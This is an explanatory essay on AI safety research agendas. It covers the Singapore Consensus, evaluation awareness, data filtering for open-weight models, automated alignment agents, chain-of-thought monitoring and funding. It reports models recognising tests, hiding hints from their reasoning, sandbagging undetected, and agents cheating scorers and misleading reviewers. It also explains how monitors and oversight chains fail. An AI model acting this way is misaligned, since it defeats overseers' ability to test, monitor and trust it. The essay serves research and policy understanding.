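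Casper and Mindermann cite the safety report on loss of control. It finds growing evidence that AI systems can do things that would help them escape human control, such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks, but it concludes that present systems are not capable enough at these things to cause a loss of control. They also cite a newer finding from the February 2026 edition, that some leading models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour as a result. The same edition warns that when AI agents work together, one agent's errors can spread and grow.

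The safety report also describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments and companies act early, they may adopt a remedy that turns out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for clear evidence, they will systematically neglect some risks. This is the same argument as the 2015 one about home insurance, but with better information about the risks. By 2026 several research groups had tested machines for the ability to undermine their overseers, which nobody could do in 2015.

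### Risk assessment

A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon can run an uplift study, which gives the same task to people with and without the model. The developer could also set the model an exam. Casper and Mindermann cite a study in which leading language models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols, but an exam does not show whether a novice can do more with the model than without it.

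In an invented example, 30 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure without the model, and 42 of another 100 complete it with the model. The measured uplift is 12 percentage points, but with groups of this size the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true uplift could be zero. Even if a larger study confirmed the 12 points, the developer would still have to decide whether that was too much. Casper and Mindermann therefore want research on practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as well as more studies of this kind.

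The Singapore Consensus also stresses that a model may behave worse than it did in any test. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that GPT-4o flattered people excessively, sometimes even affirming self-harm. Developers can get closer to the worst case by testing a version of the model that never refuses a request, or one whose internal parameters have been slightly altered.

Evaluation awareness makes all of this harder. The testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the test results were not reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test. If a model misbehaves in 5% of the relevant situations but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. They cannot correct the figure unless they know how often the model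 recognised the test.

Casper and Mindermann propose removing the cues that give a test away, watching for suspicious behaviour during it, and letting outside testers examine models deeply enough to detect and neutralise their awareness of being tested. They concede that nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test. Outside access is also difficult to arrange because developers guard their models' parameters, and testers don't want developers to train a model on the test questions. Researchers have designed "double-blind" arrangements that hide the parameters from the tester and the test from the developer. The remaining problems are mostly engineering and persuading companies to adopt these arrangements.

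Some harms appear only after release. One research group found that discussion of emotional dependence on chatbots rose sharply on a Reddit forum nearly six months before major news outlets reported it. Casper and Mindermann recommend trials of AI's effects on mental health that begin with a few people under supervision and expand gradually, as drug trials do. The main difficulty is that social effects are diffuse. If schoolchildren's essays get worse over five years, AI will be only one of many possible causes.

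### Development

The part on development uses a classic framework from safety engineering, in which engineers specify a system, build it and verify it. It has much in common with the 2015 agenda and repeats the 1994 warning about autonomous agents that Russell and colleagues quoted. It uses the term "validation" for what they called validity. Formal guarantees were central in 2015 but fill only one short section here, and Casper and Mindermann say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the leading models behave. Most of the research they describe concerns training.

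Casper and Mindermann's main example of a specification problem is a chatbot that learns to flatter. A developer trains it to give answers that people approve of, and it learns to agree with their opinions, which in some cases has reinforced delusions or suicidal plans. One proposed remedy is assistance games, in which the machine is uncertain about what the person wants and tries to find out, but people's preferences may be incomplete or easy to change. A lonely man may want the chatbot's praise tonight and wish next month that it had encouraged him to see his friends. If the chatbot has influenced which of these he prefers, it can't settle which one counts just by asking him. When people disagree with each other, Casper and Mindermann call the problem "fundamentally unsolvable", though they think procedures such as voting can produce a result that most people accept.

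Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need safeguards that survive retraining. By common benchmarks, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so if a closed model learns to carry out some cyberattack, an open one may be able to do it within a year. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and ban abusers, but someone who has downloaded a model can delete the filter and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

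Researchers have tried to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover. "Unlearning" trains a finished model to forget a subject, but Casper and Mindermann report that even the best methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Another approach is to remove dangerous text from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, cited by Casper and Mindermann, did this for biological hazards, and their model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject more than ten times as well as models protected after training.

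This result is promising, but it may not extend to other subjects. A filter that removes virology protocols has a fairly definite target, whereas much of what makes a model good at cyberattacks also makes it good at programming. Filters must also cover many languages without removing useful science, and researchers can test one properly only by training a model from scratch, which is slow and expensive. Few developers currently check what hostile retraining could do to an open-weight model before release, and Casper and Mindermann want this check to become standard practice.

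Casper and Mindermann also suggest giving systems fewer abilities to begin with. They think the hardest systems to control combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has no autonomy and no other skill. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A designer can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment, generality by making it unlearn hazardous subjects, and intelligence by using a weaker model for simple questions. These limits often have drawbacks, and Casper and Mindermann admit that the restricted systems are not always competitive. A company whose customers want one assistant for everything will be reluctant to sell them several specialised systems instead.

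### Control

The most difficult problem in controlling a running system has arisen since 2015. AI developers now use AI for much of their safety work, including testing and supervising new models, because there is too much activity for people to read. But Casper and Mindermann point out that nobody has verified that the supervising systems are aligned either. A supervisor with the same fault as the model it watches may approve the behaviour that people most need to know about.

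The Singapore Consensus lists several lines of research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers. Two capable systems can argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. People can use a weaker model they have reason to trust to help them monitor a stronger one they don't. Researchers can also calculate the reliability of a chain of supervision in which each system oversees a more capable one. If a chain has three links and each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three hold only 73% of the time. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each link would need to hold about 99.7% of the time.

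Bengio and colleagues have proposed a different kind of supervisor, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only estimates probabilities. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the chance that the action violated any reasonable reading of the safety rules, and would block the action if that chance was too high. A supervisor without goals has no reason to conspire with the agent. It could still be wrong, and it would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to judge them.

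The obstacles are unusually serious. Methods that work on today's models might fail on systems more capable than people, and human judges make systematic mistakes that a clever debater could exploit. Casper and Mindermann add that better supervision isn't purely a safety benefit, because developers could use it to build systems that people cannot monitor without it. They also warn against "safetywashing", which means describing work with no net safety value as safety research.

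People can also monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, but this works only if the chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. In experiments, models that had detected an illegitimate hint, such as that the correct answer was always "B", gave a logical argument instead of mentioning the hint. Training a model to write better-looking reasoning could make this worse, as METR also argues. Casper and Mindermann therefore want methods that keep the reasoning truthful and readable.

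### Societal resilience

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by employees of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes resilience as a topic within control in 2025. The Authority is a government body that also provided staff for the 2026 meeting. The 2026 report makes resilience a separate area because, in Casper and Mindermann's view, growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention is not enough. They cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that the number of realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Once a model that can make such videos is available for download, the remaining work is to detect the videos, remove them and help the victims.

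In cybersecurity, for example, new models have helped people find over 1,000% more security flaws in some critical software. This makes everyone safer only if defenders find the flaws before attackers do and organisations such as hospitals repair them quickly. Casper and Mindermann want AI tools that favour defenders and faster ways to install repairs, especially in essential services. Because nobody can rehearse for a kind of attack that has not happened yet, they also recommend learning from the smaller incidents of the coming months.

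Resilience to biological threats includes screening orders at companies that make DNA, so that a person with a dangerous design still cannot get the material. The screening has to work in every country, because a buyer can go to another company if one refuses.

Casper and Mindermann also want to know more about what AI systems are doing and who is responsible for them. One proposal is to give AI agents identity credentials, so that a website can tell whom an agent represents. Some popular agents already ignore the files that list the pages automated visitors should avoid, so a voluntary identity scheme would probably miss the worst offenders. Another proposal is to measure how far AI companies have automated their own research. This would include measuring how researchers divide their time between people's work and AI's, how often internal AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether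 automated safety research keeps up with automated capabilities research. Companies use their most capable models internally before outsiders see them, so governments can currently see little of this.

This area fits awkwardly in a report about technical research. Teaching the public to recognise AI-generated scams is education, and a country's plan for a biological attack is mainly its government's responsibility. Casper and Mindermann say the largest barrier to using watermarks and similar marks on AI-generated pictures is getting companies to agree on a standard and use it. Adopting existing methods would help more there than further research.

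### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report lists ten principles for developing and running AI agents. An agent should have only the permissions its current task needs (least privilege), a traceable identity, and a record of its actions that nobody can secretly alter (auditability). Before releasing it widely, developers should test it on agent tasks and introduce it in stages (validated deployment), attack it as a hostile outsider would (adversarial resilience), and check how mistakes spread when agents work together (multi-agent stability). Once it is running, operators should detect any drift from authorised behaviour (runtime assurance) and have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible steps (human oversight). They should also be able to stop the agent and undo its actions (interruptibility), and to follow its reasoning (legibility).

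Least privilege has the widest support. Authorities in Singapore, the United States and China all recommend some version of it, and security engineers have long applied it to ordinary software. Human oversight is harder to rely on, because someone who has approved 50 harmless requests will probably approve the next one without reading it, and attackers could design requests to exploit this. Data from Anthropic suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This may be a sensible adjustment, but it depends on users noticing when to interrupt.

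The principles are meant for malfunctioning, hijacked or misused agents. The companion report leaves out agents that work as designed and competently pursue the wrong goal, the problem that most worried MIRI. Some of the principles would still help, since an agent with few permissions can do less damage whatever its goal.

### Areas of mutual interest

People from rival companies and countries need a reason to share research. Casper and Mindermann use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information on which developers can cooperate with very little risk to themselves. Their model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information, because neither gains when the other's aeroplane crashes and passengers become afraid to fly. They suggest that AI developers share risk thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports, and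 filters that remove child abuse material and weapons instructions from training data.

A simple inequality helps to show where this argument works. A company gains by giving a safety method to a rival if

q × D > c

where q is the amount by which the method lowers the chance that the rival causes a serious incident, D is what such an incident would cost the company that shared the method, for instance through lost public trust, and c is the value of the competitive advantage it gives up. If q is 1% and D is $2 billion, sharing is worthwhile as long as c is below $20 million.

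A filter for child abuse material passes easily, because no company wins customers by having a better one, so c is close to zero. The result is much less clear for methods that make AI agents more dependable. Casper and Mindermann repeatedly say that doubts about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to selling agents. If that is right, the first company to solve the problem could earn far more than $20 million by keeping the solution private. Their argument that safety research is good for business therefore weakens their argument that competitors can share it cheaply.

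Scalable oversight has a similar problem, since it may let developers build more capable systems. RLHF also came from safety research and has already proved very profitable. Tests for dangerous abilities could be misused. A detailed test of what a novice needs to grow a virus would also interest someone who wanted to grow one, and a rival government might use a test of cyberattack skills to improve its attacks. In both cases, it would probably be safer to share the conclusions and an outline of the method than the full test.

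Even when sharing research costs nothing, funding it can be a problem. Suppose a good filter costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $6 million to each of three companies. Together they would gain a net $8 million, but each would lose $4 million by developing it alone, so each may wait for the others. Public funding or a joint fund would solve this. The comparison with aviation also omits that governments investigate air accidents and publish the findings, so manufacturers do not have to rely on each other's goodwill.

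The most ambitious area of mutual interest is hardware that can verify how it has been used. A chip could issue a certificate of how much computation someone ran on it, and where, without revealing the model. Two countries that agreed to limit the training of powerful systems could then check each other's compliance without disclosing the information they fear giving to a rival, which would lower c. But engineers still have to make such chips efficient, and data centre operators have to install them. The contributors' agreement shows that individuals in both countries find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that their governments would agree to use it.

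### A shared list and a shared ranking

Casper and Mindermann report "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" but concede that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Both statements can be true if the contributors agree on which subjects to include but not on their order. The main report has 13 numbered sections, many covering several subjects, and such a long list makes agreement easier because nobody has to give up a favourite topic to include someone else's.

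A group can even agree unanimously on a list when it has no common ranking to find. Suppose three contributors rank three subjects as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor A | Better tests | Open-weight safeguards | Checking AI supervisors |
| Contributor B | Open-weight safeguards | Checking AI supervisors | Better tests |
| Contributor C | Checking AI supervisors | Better tests | Open-weight safeguards |

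All three would put all three subjects on the list. A and C prefer better tests to open-weight safeguards, A and B prefer open-weight safeguards to checking AI supervisors, and B and C prefer checking AI supervisors to better tests. Whichever subject a funding body picks, a majority would prefer another. Nobody knows whether the real contributors' preferences are circular in this way, because the report contains no individual rankings.

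The report gives some guidance about priorities. Casper and Mindermann call misuse, open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight critical after the events of the past year, and they think better tests for dangerous abilities may become critical within months. They describe the science of preventing sexual deepfakes as comparatively mature. A funder could reasonably conclude that another dollar of research would advance uplift studies more than deepfake detectors. But the three critical subjects cover a large part of the report, and it does not divide a budget among them, though some polls of specialists have tried to.

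Some priorities may also conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings researchers give to "alignment". Some call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its developers intended. Others ask whether a system in use harms society, for example by spreading prejudice, even if it works as designed. A third group wants to ensure that a future system far more capable than people does not pursue its own goals and take over. The Singapore list includes all three concerns, under the headings of dependable agents, harm to children and vulnerable people, and loss of control.

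Jha and colleagues argue that work on one of these can set back another. Their example is research to stop language models from inventing facts. People who worry about misinformation want this research because the harm comes from the model's incompetence. But people who worry about a takeover fear a capable model directed at the wrong goals, and a model that understands the world and its own situation more accurately might be better at deceiving its overseers. The 2026 report includes a section on truthfulness, so a contributor from the third group could regard one of the shared priorities as slightly harmful.

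The example shows that a conflict is possible, but probably not a severe one. The objection is to making models more accurate without countermeasures, and someone could support both accuracy and countermeasures. The conflict is harder to avoid when money is short, because a grant for improving accuracy then takes money away from detecting deception. Casper and Mindermann partly avoid the dispute by defining alignment in current research as making AI behave as intended, since scientists do not yet know what goals, if any, today's models have. The definition is practical, but people can accept it while meaning quite different things by "intended".

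The choice of contributors also limits what their agreement can show. Seven people from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 letter, helped steer, organise or write the 2026 report, or are listed as contributors. People who think that talk of losing control is a distraction were probably less likely to attend. The report does draw on some critics of the Institute's earlier letters, including Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who co-wrote a paper it cites on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that they wrote in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

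Leaving policy out made agreement easier. An employee of a Chinese company and an American academic can both support research on detecting dangerous abilities without agreeing on who should stop a company that finds one. The 2023 call for a pause was itself a policy proposal, and its signatories disagreed with large parts of the letter. But Casper and Mindermann don't claim that research is the main thing missing. They write that "technical solutions alone will be far from sufficient" and that some prominent incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had for years predicted and known how to mitigate.

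They are inconsistent about how common this is. In the summary, they write that existing methods could have prevented "many" recent incidents, but in the chapter on development, they write that such methods "likely" could have prevented "some." They give no count in either place. The weaker claim is easy to believe. Most reputable companies' closed models already refuse requests to undress people in photographs, so a company whose product does this did not need a scientific discovery to prevent it. For cases like this, Casper and Mindermann recommend research into what happens inside a company when it has a working safeguard but releases the product without it.

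## 2025 and 2026: which research directions have produced results

*Expert Survey* ranks 105 technical areas of AI safety and security by how promising they are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They predicted where funding would bring progress, and several teams have since published results that test those predictions.

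### What specialists expected to work

Respondents gave each area two marks from 1 to 5. The mark for importance showed how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The mark for tractability showed how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The institute multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. It ranked the 76 areas that had at least three marks of each kind, including these:

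| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 38 | Auditing and filtering training data | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 |
| 44 | Access control for AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
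| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 62 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.08 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training searches for a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The wording of the question probably favored them, because a small team can finish a useful test in two years. Access control has one of the highest marks for importance but ranked 44th, since few respondents thought $10 million would achieve much there. Theory ranked low. The twelve people who rated verifiable AI architectures disagreed with each other more than the raters of any other area did. Researchers are similarly divided over guaranteed safe AI.

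The survey is weaker evidence that some directions are worth pursuing than its ratings suggest. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, but the institute recruited mainly researchers who had written leading papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. Many were probably judging their own field, and a researcher who thought a field hopeless would most likely have left it.

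The order of the list is much less reliable than the general optimism. Only three people rated the importance of weapons tests, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have fallen from second place to fourteenth. The institute could not rank any of the 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because too few people rated them, so the survey covers the "robust" half of the 2015 phrase far better than the "beneficial" half.

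### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

Specialists ranked data filtering in the middle of the list, but within months it produced one of the clearer results in the field. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to build an open-weight model that would lack knowledge of a dangerous subject even after someone retrained it. They suspected that refusal training and unlearning only hide the knowledge, so they filtered the training data to try to keep the model from acquiring it.

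O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. A program first looks for technical terms connected with biological threats and approves any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model then reads the rest and separates the worrying documents from ordinary biology. Because more than 90% of documents pass the first stage, the whole process takes less than 1% of the computing needed for training. For the main phase of training, the researchers were stricter and removed every document the first stage caught, about 8% of the total.

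O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some not, and tested them on a public multiple-choice exam about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. A model that always picked the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they first removed every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a version of the exam that hides the alternative answers, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

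O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps. This test produced the tenfold advantage over safeguards added later that Casper and Mindermann cite. Some models were instead protected by "circuit breaking", which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Even harmless retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text soon undid that protection, but it had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

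This is a partial remedy. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to find good text to retrain on. The exam materials cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to get, but nobody has measured how much that would slow an attacker.

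A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They rightly point out that a person who can find the passage gains less from the model, but a model that explains a difficult text is still some help.

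Filtering training data seems to remove facts from a model but not tendencies. When other groups filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise fact appears in only a few documents, which can be removed, while a model can pick up rudeness from almost any text. They also trained models on false biology to lower their exam scores, but the scores often rose.

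The models were small and far from the state of the art, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. Still, the five specialists who rated the tractability of limiting harmful abilities at 2.80 were probably too pessimistic about this approach.

### Automated alignment researchers

Flattery and deception are tendencies, so developers have to train them away. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to do this. The researchers chose ten failures, including flattery, deception, invented facts, reward hacking and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half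 an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on each other's results.

For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. With three tests, a method that closes 50% of the gap on each scores 50%, but one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. They also excluded any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

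For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always improved behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor called Petri. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests was essential.

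The agents partly remedied ten failures that people already knew how to measure. In two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

To compare the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could test their methods and revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact, but the people would presumably have revised their ideas if they had seen those results.

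The agents also tried about 150 methods, which biases the best score upward. If 150 methods all worked equally well and random noise shifted each measured score by about three points (one standard deviation), the best would look about eight points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better than their volunteers.

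In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 new runs started from a person's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Since an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers earned $150 an hour, it makes sense for people to build the tests and for agents to search for methods that pass them.

In a test closer to a company's real work, Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in Petri's audit using only about 2,400 examples, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same Petri audit that measured its success.

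A monitor that read the agents' work, including their reasoning, found that 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight attempts involved misleading the reviewer that approved each method. None of the 39 were included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

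Honest agents could cause a worse problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if automated researchers don't sabotage their work but make mistakes that nobody notices. Much alignment research can't be checked against known answers. For example, people and AI reviewers must use judgement to decide whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, and they may miss the same error. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing failures with existing tests, and they say their results may not extend to research without such tests.

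### When the model recognises the test

Even when a test exists for a failure, the failure can be hard to fix if the model can detect that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment that trained models to avoid covert behaviour, such as hiding that they had broken a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The behaviour became rarer in their evaluations, but it is difficult to say why because models can detect when they are being evaluated.

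Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of tests before training and never suspects that it is being tested. After training, it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise acts as before. The measured rate of covert behaviour falls to 2%, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed. Training that removed four fifths of the covert behaviour would also produce a rate of 2%. From this rate alone, a developer could not tell whether releasing the model would be right, as in the second case, or a serious mistake, as in the first.

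One response is to reject any method that makes a model more likely to recognise a test, as Chen and colleagues did when they worked on larger models, including the early Claude Opus 4.8. This removes the most obvious way for training to produce a false improvement, but only as far as researchers can measure this recognition. A model's written reasoning often shows that it has recognised a test, but a model can also recognise one without writing that down.

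Work on covert behaviour has improved measurement of the problem but has produced, at most, a partial remedy. The specialists in *Expert Survey* may have anticipated this. More of them rated the detection of hidden abilities, including a model's deliberate underperformance, than any other area, and they agreed about it most closely. One warned that abilities researchers already suspect are much easier to find than ones they have not thought of.

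### Reading a model's written reasoning

Testers would worry less about being fooled if they could read what a model was thinking. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that testers can partly do this for now. The paper's roughly 40 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

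The argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. To send a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to output it as text and then process that text as input. If a problem needs a long enough series of steps, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply 4,738 by 9,216.

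If seriously dangerous acts require long planning, some of the plan should appear in the model's written reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't need to, and this tendency can change. Monitors have already caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning can leave things out, and add that some harmful acts need very little reasoning.

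They also thought this advantage could disappear. Developers might reward reasoning for looking good, which METR warns against too. Training that rewards only correct final answers may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, and new designs might let models reason at length internally, without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the result, and take it into account before release.

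Researchers have not settled how to measure how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an inexpensive method in which a language model grades the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). These grades can show that reasoning has become unreadable, but they are less useful when a clear and apparently complete explanation omits the real reason for the answer.

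In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got through sabotage exercises unnoticed. The model card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

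OpenAI gives several reasons for calm. The worst results came from tests in which people told the model to hide. Its researchers found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, so the evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

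That last figure is weaker evidence of better behaviour if the flags depend partly on the written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring covers. If monitors catch 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, and both misbehave equally often, the second will receive half as many flags. Astra may well be better behaved, since monitors can also track what a model does and OpenAI reports improvement on other tests. But a fall in monitorability makes every result that relies on monitoring harder to trust, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

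Astra's design has also revived the warning about new architectures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once so the model can reason more before it writes anything. The safety experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and his co-author on the 2025 paper, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

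OpenAI measured monitorability and published the unfavorable result, as that paper recommended, then released the model. Korbak and colleagues had accepted that a developer might trade a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment, but OpenAI called this loss substantial, so the release doesn't fit that trade-off. Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring models, though it has never been a solution to misalignment. OpenAI's evidence suggests it is less useful than it was a year ago.

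### How much of this research there is

Safety is usually described as a very small share of AI research. In 2024 Semafor reported that it accounted for only 2%, citing a study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data through the end of 2023, shows that safety research grew especially fast that year but remained a tiny part of the field because it started from such a low base.

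ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Over those years, annual output grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from very little.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, more than the 484 that an earlier model predicted. ETO's total works out at more than 9,000 articles a year, and those 620 people could hardly have written about 15 each. Most of the articles must come from people outside that estimate, probably including many engineers who make ordinary systems more reliable and would not call themselves safety researchers.

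Neither count is wrong. As ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no standard category in the main research archives, so anyone counting the papers has to invent a definition first. That definition would matter a great deal if a government tried to enforce the proposal that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, because a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling reliability work it needed to do anyway.

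Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies do, since companies publish only part of their research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to calculate safety's share of the companies' publications, but warns readers that the link between this share and what they really want to know is doubtful.

In its first round, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. The average grant is about £450,000, roughly three times the average in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme. The money comes from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), so about a fifth of the funding for this independent research comes from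 a company whose products the researchers may criticise. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of safety research and planned to spend $40 million on them.

These sums are large by the standards of 2015, but the specialists assumed an extra $10 million for each area when they judged whether it was tractable. At that rate, the Alignment Project's first round would fund only three or four of the 105 areas, and Open Philanthropy's $40 million would fund another four.

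## 2025 and 2026: experts disagree on whether research is enough

More money would pay for work in more of these areas, but the results could still come too late. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak signed the 2015 request for research, the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence.

### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Many leading companies say they intend to build it within a decade. The signatories list dangers ranging from people losing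 their economic value to human extinction.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the petition's launch on 22 October. Other signatories included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed through the campaign group Ekō. Most signatories are not AI researchers, so the total is better evidence of broad public support than of expert opinion.

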